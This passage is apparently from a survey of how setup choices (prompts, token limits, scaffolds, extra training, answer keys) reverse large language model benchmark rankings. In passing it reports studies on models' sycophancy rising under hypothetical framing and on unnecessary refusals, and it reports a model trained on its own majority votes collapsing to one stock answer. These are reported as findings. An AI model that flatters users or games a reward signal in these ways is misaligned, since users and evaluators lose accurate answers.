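The order of the table may not hold for stronger models either. Padding lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 1.9 points and GPT-5's by only 0.8. Paraphrases, which barely affected the open models, lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 points and Claude Opus 4.5's by only 0.4. Romanou and colleagues ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, so the 5.7-point drop may not occur at its usual settings. It is still a good reason to include paraphrases when comparing frontier models, even if they barely affect smaller ones.

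### System prompts and output instructions

System prompts are a natural condition to vary because companies revise them often. In *CreditAudit*, Song, An and colleagues (2026) wrote ten ordinary system prompts, with instructions such as to be concise, to check its work or to give only the letter of its answer. They ran 13 models with each prompt on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU).

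Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite averaged 67.3% over the ten prompts and GLM-4.5 averaged 66.8%, but GLM-4.5 scored higher under six of the ten. The top-ranked model, Seed-1.6, led Gemini-2.5-Pro by 1.7 points on average but trailed it under two prompts, by 1.0 and 0.3 points. Both models stayed at least 7 points ahead of third-placed Seed-1.6-Flash under every prompt.

Many of these swaps could be due to chance. All the scores are whole percentages, which suggests 100 questions per benchmark and 300 in total. If a model's answers were coin flips on 60 of those questions and fixed on the rest, rerunning the same prompt would give scores with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. Across the ten prompts, the models' standard deviations ranged from 0.6 to 2.6 points. Song and colleagues interpret this spread as sensitivity to the prompt, but they report no reruns of the same prompt to show how much of the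 spread would occur anyway. They also assign credit grades from AAA to BBB by dividing the models into quarters according to their spread, so some models get the worst grade even if all the models are stable.

One reversal in their data is too large to be noise. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite led GLM-4.5 under seven of the ten prompts but trailed it by 20 and 21 points under two others. Each of those gaps is about three standard errors, even in an unpaired comparison. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite scored 51% and 45% under those two prompts and between 71% and 77% under the other eight. Its scores on the other two benchmarks did not drop sharply under the same two prompts.

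Smaller effects can still move models several places where scores are close together. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, ranked 15 models under different prompt variants. The median model's overall score varied by 0.034 across the prompts, while the best and worst models differed by 0.242. Kendall's tau between two prompts' rankings averaged 0.68, so about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order, and some models moved by as many as seven places. In the middle of the table, a change of 0.01 or 0.02 was enough to move a model past several others.

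The effect can be even larger if each developer chooses its own prompt. On a leaderboard for embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for tasks such as search, *One prompt is not enough* (2026) gave one model its best prompt and left the others on the default. This moved bge-large from fifth place to third. When the other models got their worst prompts, every model could reach first place, including the one that had been last. These results show how much prompt selection can improve a model's rank, but they are not lead reversals because the models received different treatment.

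### The minority share on alignment benchmarks

*SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) measures how often ordinary setup choices change which of two models looks safer or more truthful. The paper tests three open models, Qwen-2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Yi-1.5-9B, on five benchmarks. These cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), recognition of implicit hate speech (ToxiGen), and refusal of harmless requests that look dangerous (XSTest).

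The team varied four parts of the setup:

- the prompt template: a minimal instruction, one that gives the model a role, a detailed one, or one that asks for step-by-step reasoning;
- the number of worked examples in the prompt: none, three or five;
- the randomness in the model's choice of words: none, moderate or high;
- the scoring path: the software either searches the model's written answer for a label or compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the listed answers.

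Written answers have 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 conditions. Comparing probabilities involves no random choice of words, so it adds only 4 × 3 = 12, for a total of 48. CrowS-Pairs uses only probability comparisons, so it has 12 conditions.

For each pair of models, A and B, Li and colleagues counted the conditions in which each led. The minority share is the smaller count divided by the number of conditions. It ranges from 0%, if the lead never reverses, to 50%. The table gives the highest share among the three pairs.

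| Benchmark | All conditions | Written answers only | Probabilities only | Without the riskier settings | Orders seen, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 40.7% | 5 |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 40.7% | 4 |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 44.4% | 5 |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | n/a | 25.0% | 0% | 3 |

On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 conditions (47.9%) contradicted the more common order. If the other 25 all agreed with it, two evaluators who each picked a condition at random would disagree about the leader about half the time. On XSTest the share was lower, but all six possible orders of the three models occurred in at least one condition.

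Part of this instability comes from switching between scoring probabilities and scoring written answers. When scored by probabilities alone, the three models had the same order in all 12 TruthfulQA conditions. But on every benchmark that allowed written answers, reversals remained even when only written answers were counted. On ToxiGen and XSTest, the share of reversals was at least as high among written answers as in the full set.

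The riskier settings were the step-by-step template and high randomness, which are less standard for these benchmarks. Leaving both out removed the reversals on CrowS-Pairs and reduced the number of different model orders on XSTest from six to five, but the minority share rose on ToxiGen and XSTest. This share is a proportion of the conditions tested, so removing some conditions can raise it, and shares from studies with different sets of conditions are hard to compare.

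Li and colleagues also checked whether answers that the software could not read explained the reversals. Under the step-by-step template, it could read only 88% of answers on ToxiGen and 91% on XSTest, so they kept only conditions in which it read at least 95% of every model's answers. The shares on TruthfulQA, BBQ and CrowS-Pairs stayed the same. ToxiGen's rose to 36.1%, and XSTest's fell to 28.2%, though all six orders still occurred. Unreadable answers are not the main cause, but the check does not detect answers that the software misreads.

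The study does not test whether each reversal is more than noise. It used one set of 292 or 295 questions per benchmark, which gives a score near 50% a standard error of about 2.9 points. Small random differences alone could give two equally good models a minority share near 50%, so a high share may indicate a near tie rather than a strong response to the prompt. On TruthfulQA, Li and colleagues repeated four conditions with three random subsets, each with 80% of the questions, and the order stayed the same, but this is a weak test because the subsets overlap heavily. The three models are also small, and the team ran them in a compressed form meant for consumer hardware.

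A small 2026 project compared prompt changes with plain reruns across 14 models and three misalignment tests, for honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The testers reworded each prompt in 26 ways, then ran the original 20 times and each variation four times. On the sycophancy test, rewording changed almost every model's score more than rerunning the same prompt did, but the difference was less clear on the other two tests. Most effects varied unpredictably from model to model, but presenting the situation as hypothetical consistently increased sycophancy, especially in weaker models, so a weak and a strong model could swap places under that framing. Two or three base prompts per test are too few to show how often such swaps would occur on a full benchmark.

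### Is rigid grading to blame?

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from grading software that marks correct answers wrong if their wording or format is unexpected. Models differ in how they phrase answers, so these errors change the ranking. A judge that compares meanings would make fewer of them.

Seven models answered questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and both conventional software and a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, graded the answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Under the judge, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. Changing only the option labels, from letters to numbers, completely reversed the conventional ranking of the four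 open models. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between two templates' rankings, with the same models in both columns.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The MATH result supports the argument particularly well because the conventional grader for MATH uses algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions, and the ranking was as stable under that grader as under the judge. A second judge, GPT-4o-mini, gave nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge. Human graders also agreed closely with the judge on a sample of answers.

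This is strong evidence that bad grading can create reversals, but it leaves much of the reordering unexplained. Even under the judge, the four open models' rankings on GPQA Diamond correlated at only 0.50. The paper's main figure for that benchmark is 0.90, but it includes three commercial models, and adding models that are far ahead raises the correlation without making the order of close pairs more stable.

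Human grading also suggests that the prompt template can change whether a model answers correctly. For each benchmark, people graded one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. The verdict was the same under every template for 86% of questions on ARC-Challenge, but only 52% on GPQA Diamond. The models generated their answers without random sampling, so the template is the likely cause of the differences.

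For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the task changed as well as the grader. Conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the listed answers, while the judge graded an answer the model wrote out. Hua and colleagues therefore can't attribute the whole improvement to more tolerant matching.

The objection applies to some of the other studies more than others. Mizrahi and colleagues scored their BIG-bench tasks by exact match, so rigid grading may well have exaggerated the disagreement. Song and colleagues also used software to extract answers, and a judge might restore some of the points that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite lost under two prompts. In Alzahrani and colleagues' tests, the software read the model's probabilities for the answer letters, so it could not misread a written answer. A model that favors a particular letter would also choose it if a judge graded the answers.

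The objection is weaker for *SafetyRepro*, where the reversals remained after conditions with many unreadable answers were removed. The two studies also differ on which scoring path is more stable. Scoring by probabilities gave unstable rankings in Hua and colleagues' tests, but it gave the only ranking without reversals in Li and colleagues' tests on TruthfulQA, perhaps because Hua and colleagues' templates changed the labels of the answer options, while Li and colleagues' templates mostly changed the instructions.

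Kostić and colleagues' results show that a ranking can be stable under strict grading, and that using a language model as judge does not guarantee stability. Their ranking barely changed on MMLU, where software checked for one correct letter, and was less stable on AMEGA, where a language model graded the answers. The judge also has its own prompt, and *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that rewording it can also reorder the models under test.

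### Why models respond differently

Models seem to do best with different prompt formats, probably because they saw different ones in training. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) looked for each model's best template on a range of datasets. The best template was the same across models for only about 30% of datasets, and the worst was the same for about 43%. Training on more templates improved performance and made it less dependent on the prompt, as one would expect if familiarity matters. Mizrahi and colleagues found that, on the simple word tasks, models based on LLaMA matched those based on T5 when each had its best instruction, but scored lower on average because they did poorly with many of the instructions.

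Familiarity with the published questions may matter too. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) paraphrased benchmark questions and found that only a small fraction of models kept their accuracy stable and very few improved. A model that had memorized the original wording would lose accuracy, but so would any model if the paraphrases were harder to understand.

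Failures to follow the required format produce a different pattern, in which a model scores normally under most prompts and far lower under a few. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's results on MMLU-Pro look like this. Testers can read a few dozen of the answers marked wrong to check whether the reasoning is also wrong or only the format.

Refusals can also change the order, since a cautious system prompt may make one model decline questions that another still answers. The evidence is indirect. XSTest, which measures unnecessary refusals, was the benchmark where all six orders occurred, but Li and colleagues changed several parts of the setup at once and did not isolate the effect of caution. On an ordinary knowledge test, a refusal usually counts as a wrong answer, so testers need to count refusals separately from other errors to see this effect.

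Finally, models differ in how much they have to gain or lose. In Kostić and colleagues' data, the strongest models lost 9 to 10 points on MMLU when synonyms replaced the original words, while Llama-3.2-1B, which originally scored only 25.7%, lost 0.9 points. A harmful change therefore tends to shrink the gap between a strong model and a very weak one, but it rarely reverses their order because the weak model is still far behind. This pattern is not general, since larger models lost more than smaller ones on MMLU but less on SQuAD and AMEGA.

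### Choosing prompt changes for a comparison

For a multiple-choice benchmark, the order and labels of the answer options are the most important things to vary. Changing them is easy, doesn't alter the meaning of the question, and has reversed large leads. Shuffling the options separately for each question, with the same shuffle for both models, also prevents either model from benefiting from a preference for one letter.

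Testers should next vary the instructions about the form of the answer, including those in the system prompt. A useful set would include one prompt for the answer alone, one that allows reasoning first, and one that requires the format of the intended application. If the benchmark can score either written answers or answer probabilities, testers should run both methods but report them separately, because they measure different things.

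Paraphrases are worth including for open-ended tasks and for frontier models, where the evidence that they are harmless is weakest. A few very different wordings will probably reveal more than dozens of tiny edits like those that left the MMLU ranking almost unchanged. Typos matter if real users will make them, but they are poorly suited to finding reversals because they tend to hurt all models alike. Padding with stray characters reordered small open models more than any other change in Romanou and colleagues' tests. It belongs in a comparison of such models if the software that builds the prompts might add stray characters by accident.

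## How computing budget, agent software and further training reorder models

A larger token budget, a different scaffold or extra training can let a system solve problems it could not solve before. These interventions often move scores by ten points or more, so they can reverse larger leads than most rewordings of a prompt can.

### Why accuracy curves cross

A token budget limits how many tokens (words or parts of words) a model may generate for each question. If a model reaches the limit before giving an answer, testers usually mark the question wrong. Its score is then the share of questions it finishes multiplied by its accuracy on those questions.

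Suppose model A writes short solutions and model B writes long ones. With a limit of 512 tokens, A finishes 90% of the questions and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 54%. B finishes only 40% and gets 85% of those right, for a score of 34%. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, both finish every question. If their accuracy on finished questions stays the same, B now leads by 85% to 60%, so the lead must have changed somewhere between the two limits.

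Guedes de Souza and Panisson measured such curves for four open models in *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026): LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B. They set seven limits, from 64 to 4,096 tokens, on GSM8K (1,319 questions), MATH-500 (500 questions) and GPQA Diamond (198 questions). The table gives the top two models at some of these limits. The z-values are the square roots of the paper's McNemar statistics, which test the difference between two systems on the same questions.

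| Benchmark | Token limit | First | Second | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 256 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 62.4% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.6% | 7.7 |
| GSM8K | 512 | GPT-OSS 20B, 79.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 76.6% | 1.7 |
| GSM8K | 1,024 | GPT-OSS 20B, 92.3% | Qwen-3 32B, 80.2% | 9.3 |
| MATH-500 | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 63.3% | GPT-OSS 20B, 48.2% | 6.6 |
| MATH-500 | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 70.8% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 67.1% | 1.6 |
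| GPQA | 512 | LLaMA-3 8B, 21.2% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 13.6% | 2.1 |
| GPQA | 1,024 | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 40.9% | GPT-OSS 20B, 27.8% | 3.1 |
| GPQA | 4,096 | GPT-OSS 20B, 51.0% | LLaMA-3.3 70B, 50.0% | 0.1 |

The GSM8K reversal is too large to be chance. LLaMA-3.3 70B leads GPT-OSS by 13.8 points at 256 tokens. At 1,024 tokens, GPT-OSS leads second-placed Qwen-3 by 12.1 points, so it leads LLaMA-3.3 70B by at least as much. On MATH-500, a 15.1-point lead for LLaMA-3.3 70B becomes a 3.7-point deficit. The change in the gap is clearly real, but the new leader is uncertain. On GPQA, the final order is indistinguishable from chance.

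With a 512-token limit, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, leads on GPQA with 21.2%, which is below the 25% expected from guessing randomly among the four options. It probably leads because its answers are shorter rather than because it is better at science. Once the limit doubles, it trails LLaMA-3.3 70B by at least 13 points.

Qwen-3 32B writes out long reasoning before it answers. Even with 4,096 tokens, it failed to finish 59.7% of the GPQA questions, which capped its score at 40.3%, while LLaMA-3.3 70B failed to finish only 0.5%. Guedes de Souza and Panisson therefore rescored the models on only the questions all four had finished. GPT-OSS still led Qwen-3 on GSM8K at 4,096 tokens, by 95.9% to 93.2%, but Qwen-3 overtook it on MATH-500, scoring 86.7% on the shared questions.

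Which of these scores is more useful depends on the application. If the application has a strict limit, an unfinished answer is a failure. If it doesn't, testers should raise the limit until nearly all answers finish. Dropping the unfinished questions makes the test easier, because models tend to write more on hard questions.

The paper also suggests that models sometimes overthink. On 3% to 19% of questions, depending on the model and benchmark, a model gave a correct answer at one limit and a wrong one at a larger limit, even when only finished answers counted. The experiment is a poor test of this idea because the limit was only a cutoff and the models always chose the most probable next token. A model that finishes in 400 tokens should write the same 400 tokens whether the limit is 512 or 4,096. Unless the serving software passed the limit to the models, the changed answers more likely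 come from small numerical inconsistencies on the servers, which can change which token a model chooses when two are almost equally probable. In that case, the 3% to 19% measures how much answers vary between identical runs.

For the same reason, testers can use less computation by running each model once with the largest limit, recording the length of every answer, and calculating the scores at all smaller limits from the same outputs. This also avoids the noise that rerunning the model at each limit would add to the curves. The method fails if the model knows its limit and adjusts to it.

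### Thinking levels and time limits

Many commercial models have a thinking level, a setting that controls how much they reason before answering. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) tested models at several thinking levels on 820 problems that combine different kinds of reasoning. It reports ability in logits, a scale based on the logarithm of the odds, and its leaderboard spans about 3 logits.

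Going from the low to the high level raised Claude 4.6 Opus's estimated ability by 0.92 logits and GPT 5.4's by 0.62. The 0.30 difference between these gains is too large to be noise, because the 95% interval on each ability estimate is about ±0.05. If GPT 5.4 had led by 0.2 logits at the low level, it would have trailed by 0.1 at the high level.

The six models that the paper calls strong gainers improved by 0.62 to 0.92 logits. Their gains imply an s of about 0.19 logits, so under the normal model a lead of 0.1 logits would have a 30% chance of reversing. The true risk across all models is probably higher, because these six all gained a lot, whereas GPT 5.4 Pro, for example, gained only 0.012 logits from the high level to the extra-high one.

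Raising the thinking level from low to medium also helped more on some subjects than others, with an average gain of 0.42 logits on spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 on problems about following constraints. Changing the thinking level is therefore more likely to reorder models on a reasoning benchmark than on an instruction-following benchmark.

Long runs also fail more often for technical reasons. In the same study, 2.3% of GPT 5.4's runs at the extra-high level failed, which pushed that level's plain average below the high level's. The paper's statistical model excludes failed runs instead of scoring them as zero, and ranks the extra-high level higher. Testers who raise the budget need to decide beforehand how to treat such failures.

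Time limits can affect rankings, as token limits can. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 50 minutes for each of 642 programming tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks, but the code it had already written passed on 65 of them. If the other 13 had also passed with more time, its score would have risen from 94.9% to 96.9%, ahead of GLM-5.3 (95.6%) and GPT-5.6 Sol (95.5%), assuming their scores stayed the same.

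### Many attempts at the same question

Testers can also use computing power for repeated attempts. The pass@k score counts a question as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

On *SWE-Serve*, a benchmark of 53 programming tasks (Williams, Farris and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4 Flash and one configuration of GPT-5.6 Luna each solved an average of 55% of tasks per attempt. DeepSeek led on tasks solved at least once in three attempts, 74% to 64%, but Luna led on tasks solved in all three, 45% to 42%. The gaps are about five tasks and two tasks, so they are weak evidence about these two models, but they illustrate how the same outputs can favor either system depending on how attempts are scored.

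Yue and colleagues reported a larger effect of this kind in 2025. They compared base models with versions of the same models trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them with many attempts.

An invented example with 100 questions shows how this can happen. On each attempt, the trained model has a 90% chance of solving each of 60 questions and no chance on the other 40. The base model has a 30% chance on the same 60 and a 5% chance on the other 40. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance on a single attempt.

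| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 54% |
| 4 | 53% | 60% |
| 6 | 64% | 60% |
| 16 | 82% | 60% |
| 64 | 98% | 60% |

The trained model is more reliable on the questions it can solve, but the base model solves a wider range of questions at least occasionally. Yue and colleagues drew a similar conclusion about real models. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) describes them as arguing that reinforcement learning improves how models sample answers but adds no new reasoning patterns.

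Lucky guesses weaken that inference. Ten random guesses at a question with four options include the right one 94% of the time, so a model can get a high pass@k on such questions with little reasoning. A base model that varies its answers more will also get more questions right by luck than a trained model that repeats the same wrong answer. To rule out lucky guesses, testers would have to check the reasoning behind the successful attempts or use questions that are very hard to guess.

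### When to vary the budget

Testers should vary the budget if users will face different limits, or if either model often reaches the limit in the first run. The quickest way to check the latter is to count unfinished answers. If both models finish almost everything, raising a plain cutoff can't change much, and testers should vary the thinking level next.

The limit should be set in the unit that matters to the user, because models that use the same number of tokens can differ in cost and time. On SWE-Serve, four models tied at 64% but cost between $0.95 and $7.24 per task and took between 25.5 and 99.9 minutes on average. A 30-minute limit would probably have hurt Kimi K3, the slowest of the four, far more than GPT-5.6 Terra, the fastest. Pass@k suits applications that can check whether an answer is correct, for example by running software tests. A user who sees only one answer needs the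 single-attempt score.

### Why scaffolds affect models differently

A scaffold controls what a model sees of its earlier work and what happens after an error, so it can make up for a weakness that one model has and another lacks.

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the scaffold can widen the gap between two models from zero to 100 percentage points. In its test, agents downloaded records from an unreliable data service. When the scaffold repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result, seven models submitted identical data and all scored 100%. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still scored 100%, GPT-4o scored 40%, and GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B scored zero.

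The same team tested three models with the four scaffolds that come with tau-bench, a benchmark of customer service tasks. The tool-calling scaffold uses the model's built-in format for calling tools. The few-shot scaffold adds worked examples, act prompts the model to write actions as plain text, and react prompts it to write its reasoning before each action. The table gives the number of tasks solved out of 15.

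| Scaffold | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool-calling | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| Few-shot | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Act | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| React | 8 | 7 | 6 |

Only Haiku and GPT-4o change places. GPT-4o leads by one task under few-shot and act, and Haiku leads by one under react. Sonnet solved 11 tasks with the tool-calling scaffold and 13 when the team reran it, so rerunning alone changed a score by more than either one-task lead. The grid is too small to establish a reversal. It gives somewhat better evidence that the choice of scaffold affects scores, because all three models did worst under react.

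The scaffolds also treat errors differently. The tool-calling scaffold ends the task if a model writes a badly formatted tool call, while react lets the model continue. Tool-calling could therefore put models that often make this mistake at a disadvantage.

### A reversal traced to its source

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the scaffold, or harness, often matters more than the model on long tasks. As evidence, it reports that adding the search tool WarpGrep to otherwise identical software reversed the order of MiniMax 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro, the predecessor of SWE-Bench Pro V2. The paper cites a leaderboard page published in March 2026 by Morph, the company behind WarpGrep. It gives neither the models' scores nor a significance test.

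The other reported figures suggest that the lead was tiny. WarpGrep reportedly raised scores by 2.1 to 2.2 points across models. If both models' gains fell in that range, the gap between them changed by at most 0.2 points, allowing for rounding. That is about 1.5 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro's public set. Either the models were practically tied beforehand, or the comparison gave WarpGrep to only one of them. Neither case supports the claim that scaffolds reverse substantial leads.

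The paper's own experiment is more informative. It ran three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, twice each. The minimal scaffold keeps the full history and does not retry failed tool calls. The improved scaffold condenses the history and retries failed calls. The full scaffold does the same, but also checks the agent's work and can return to an earlier state.

| Model | Minimal | Improved | Full |
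|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Three pairs of models, each compared across three pairs of scaffolds, give nine comparisons, and the models' order reverses in six. GLM-5.1 scores 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one, and goes from 2.5 points behind GPT-5.4 to 2 points ahead.

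The standard error of a gap on 100 tasks is typically about 5 points, and no gap in the table is larger. But the two runs of each combination differed by at most one point, which is surprisingly little for agents, and GLM-5.1 overtook GPT-5.4 in both. The reversal may therefore be real on these 100 tasks, but another 100 could give a different order.

The grid gives an s of about 2.7 points for the change from minimal to improved and 5.3 points for the change from improved to full. For planning a comparison, this means a 2-point lead would have roughly a 23% chance of reversing under the first change and 35% under the second. These estimates are rough because they come from only three models and some of the variation is noise.

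### How 0.3% of the variance can reorder two models

Dan and colleagues reached a very different conclusion about scaffolds. They ran three open models on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2 with three scaffolds: mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line, and Pi and OpenCode, which add tools for reading, searching and editing files.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
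| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

The scaffold explained 0.29% of the variance in whether an agent solved a task, compared with 2.65% for the model and 31.7% for the task. Yet GLM-5.3 ranked above Kimi K3 under the Pi scaffold and below it under the other two.

Converting the shares into percentage points shows why this is possible. The average success rate in the table is 93.9%, so the variance of a single outcome is 0.939 × 0.061, or about 0.057. The scaffold accounts for 0.29% of that variance, or 0.000166, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.013, or 1.3 percentage points. The share looks negligible because most of the total variance comes from differences between tasks and random variation between runs, which largely average out over 642 tasks.

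Only the interaction between model and scaffold can reorder the models. It accounts for another 0.36% of the variance, or 1.4 points by the same calculation. A model's score under one scaffold typically deviates by that much from the score predicted by the model's average and the scaffold's average. Changing the scaffold can move the gap between two models by more than 1.4 points, because the gaps before and after the change each involve two such deviations.

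Switching from mini-SWE-agent to Pi shifted the gap between Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 by 2.5 points, enough to overturn Kimi's 1.9-point lead. Inkling's score changed more, falling by 5.8 points, but the model was already too far behind to change places with either of the others.

The rank reversal between Kimi and GLM may not be real. Under Pi, GLM solved 620 tasks and Kimi 616, with one counted attempt per task. Pi also supplied a version of Node, the program that runs JavaScript, that differed from the grader's. The mismatch crashed the grader on five of Kimi's runs and two of GLM's, and the study counted all seven as failures. If all seven had passed, GLM would have led by 622 to 621.

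The two teams disagree largely because they tested different kinds of models and scaffolds. Zhang, Xu and colleagues picked three models with almost equal coding scores and deliberately made one scaffold basic. They found that the scaffold accounted for 7.8 times as much variance as the model. Dan and colleagues used three working scaffolds and included a model well behind the other two, and found that the model accounted for about nine times as much variance as the scaffold. How likely a particular pair of models is to swap ranks depends on how far one leads the other and on the interaction between model and scaffold, so neither ratio measures it.

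### When to vary the scaffold

Developers often recommend running their models in their own scaffolds. Williams and colleagues tested whether this helps the two top models on SWE-Serve. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both scored 75.5% with mini-SWE-agent over three runs of the 53 tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6% with OpenAI's Codex, and Opus 5 scored 69.8% with Anthropic's Claude Code. This 3.8-point gap is a difference of six successes, with 159 attempts per model, and could easily be due to chance.

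The models started level and then moved to different scaffolds, so this is not a lead reversal. It is still a reason not to assume that a developer's own software gives the best score. Zhang, Xu and colleagues, however, cite a case in which Claude Code raised the SWE-bench Pro score of an earlier model, Opus 4.5, by 9.5 points compared with a standard scaffold.

Someone choosing between finished products should test each model in the software it comes with and describe the result as a comparison of products. A company that will put the model into its own software should test both models there. A tester making a general claim about the models should use at least two quite different scaffolds if the lead is only a few points. A 20-point lead usually needs less checking, but the data-service task shows why testers should still look at which jobs the scaffold does for the model. Testers should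 also check the logs for crashes and installation errors before attributing a reversal to the models.

### Training every model before the test

A model can score well because its developer trained it on similar tasks, while an equally capable model had no training on the format. The *train-before-test* method is meant to remove this advantage by giving every model relevant training before the evaluation. Wang and Heckel report that Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) found that this made model rankings agree better across related benchmarks.

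The original method uses supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from questions paired with example answers. Many benchmarks have no suitable training set, and the choice of data affects the result. When Wang and Heckel trained one small model separately on 1,000 examples from each of four sources, its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points.

Their alternative needs only one question with a known answer. The model first trains on that question repeatedly, with a reward for correct answers, and learns what kind of output the task requires. It then writes 32 answers to each benchmark question. The method treats the most common answer as correct and rewards the attempts that match it, so the model trains on the benchmark's questions without the answer key.

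After this training, the correlation between a group of open models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, rose from 0.58 to 0.91. If the scores follow a bivariate normal distribution, the share of model pairs whose order differed between the two benchmarks fell from about 30% to 13%. The rankings on GSM8K and a variant of it agreed both before and after the training.

Many pairs of models must have changed places on at least one benchmark for the agreement to rise this much. In this case, the order before the intervention may be misleading. If two tests of school mathematics rank the models differently, and the difference largely disappears once every model has been trained on the format, familiarity with the format is a likely cause of the original disagreement.

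Agreement between the benchmarks does not prove that the new rankings are right. After training, scores also depend on how quickly each model learns from this particular method, which could affect both benchmarks in the same way. Wang and Heckel did rule out the simpler possibility that the gains came from fitting the particular questions used in training. They trained several models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

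The method also changes how base models compare with their fine-tuned versions. In published scores, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. After Wang and Heckel trained the base model and the fine-tuned versions with their method, the gap almost vanished, and the base model overtook several of the others. Differences in testing may explain some of the change, because the published scores came from papers with varying test conditions, while the new tests limited every answer to 3,072 tokens.

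These results partly support Yue and colleagues' view of reinforcement learning. If a base model can match specialized models after brief practice with one known answer, much of the specialized models' advantage was probably an ability the base model already had but rarely used. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which learned from a stronger model's answers, kept its lead after the extra training, so some kinds of training do seem to add lasting ability.

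The method can fail badly on unfamiliar tasks if testers skip the first step. Without that step, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of cases on a benchmark of medical diagnoses, because its answers could earn the reward just by matching each other. Majority voting also suits tasks with short answers better than programming, where correct programs can look completely different.

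Testers should consider training before the test when they compare base models with specialized ones, when the benchmark has an unusual format, or when the eventual user plans to fine-tune the chosen model. They need to be able to train the models, and the training takes substantial extra computing. For one small model on GSM8K, an ordinary evaluation took 19 minutes, Wang and Heckel's method took about two hours, and supervised fine-tuning took more than ten. A buyer who will use a model as it comes should rely on the score without extra training, even if the leader's advantage comes partly from familiarity, because the buyer will benefit from that familiarity too.

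## How judges, raters and answer keys reorder models

Testers can change the order of two systems without running either one again, by scoring the same outputs in a different way.

### A corrected answer key

In an audit published in November 2026, Lu and colleagues compared two relation extraction methods, an ATLOP-style model and P3M, on 498 documents from the dataset DocRED. Relation extraction systems read a document and list the facts it states about pairs of people, places or organizations. DocRED's original answer key left out many true facts, and a later, corrected key added 10,887 for these documents.

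The audit compared how much each method's F1 dropped between facts stated within one sentence and facts spread over several. F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of predicted facts that are correct with the share of true facts found. Researchers often take a small drop as a sign that a method can connect information across sentences.

| Answer key | ATLOP-style model's drop minus P3M's | 95% interval |
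|---|---|---|
| Original | +0.0309 | +0.0167 to +0.0455 |
| Corrected | −0.0053 | −0.0190 to +0.0086 |
| Size of the shift | 0.0363 | 0.0204 to 0.0529 |

P3M had the smaller drop under the original answer key, but the ATLOP-style model had the smaller drop under the corrected key. The interval for the shift excludes zero, so correcting the key changed the comparison. P3M lost its lead, but the interval for the difference under the corrected key includes zero, so the data do not show that the ATLOP-style model is ahead.

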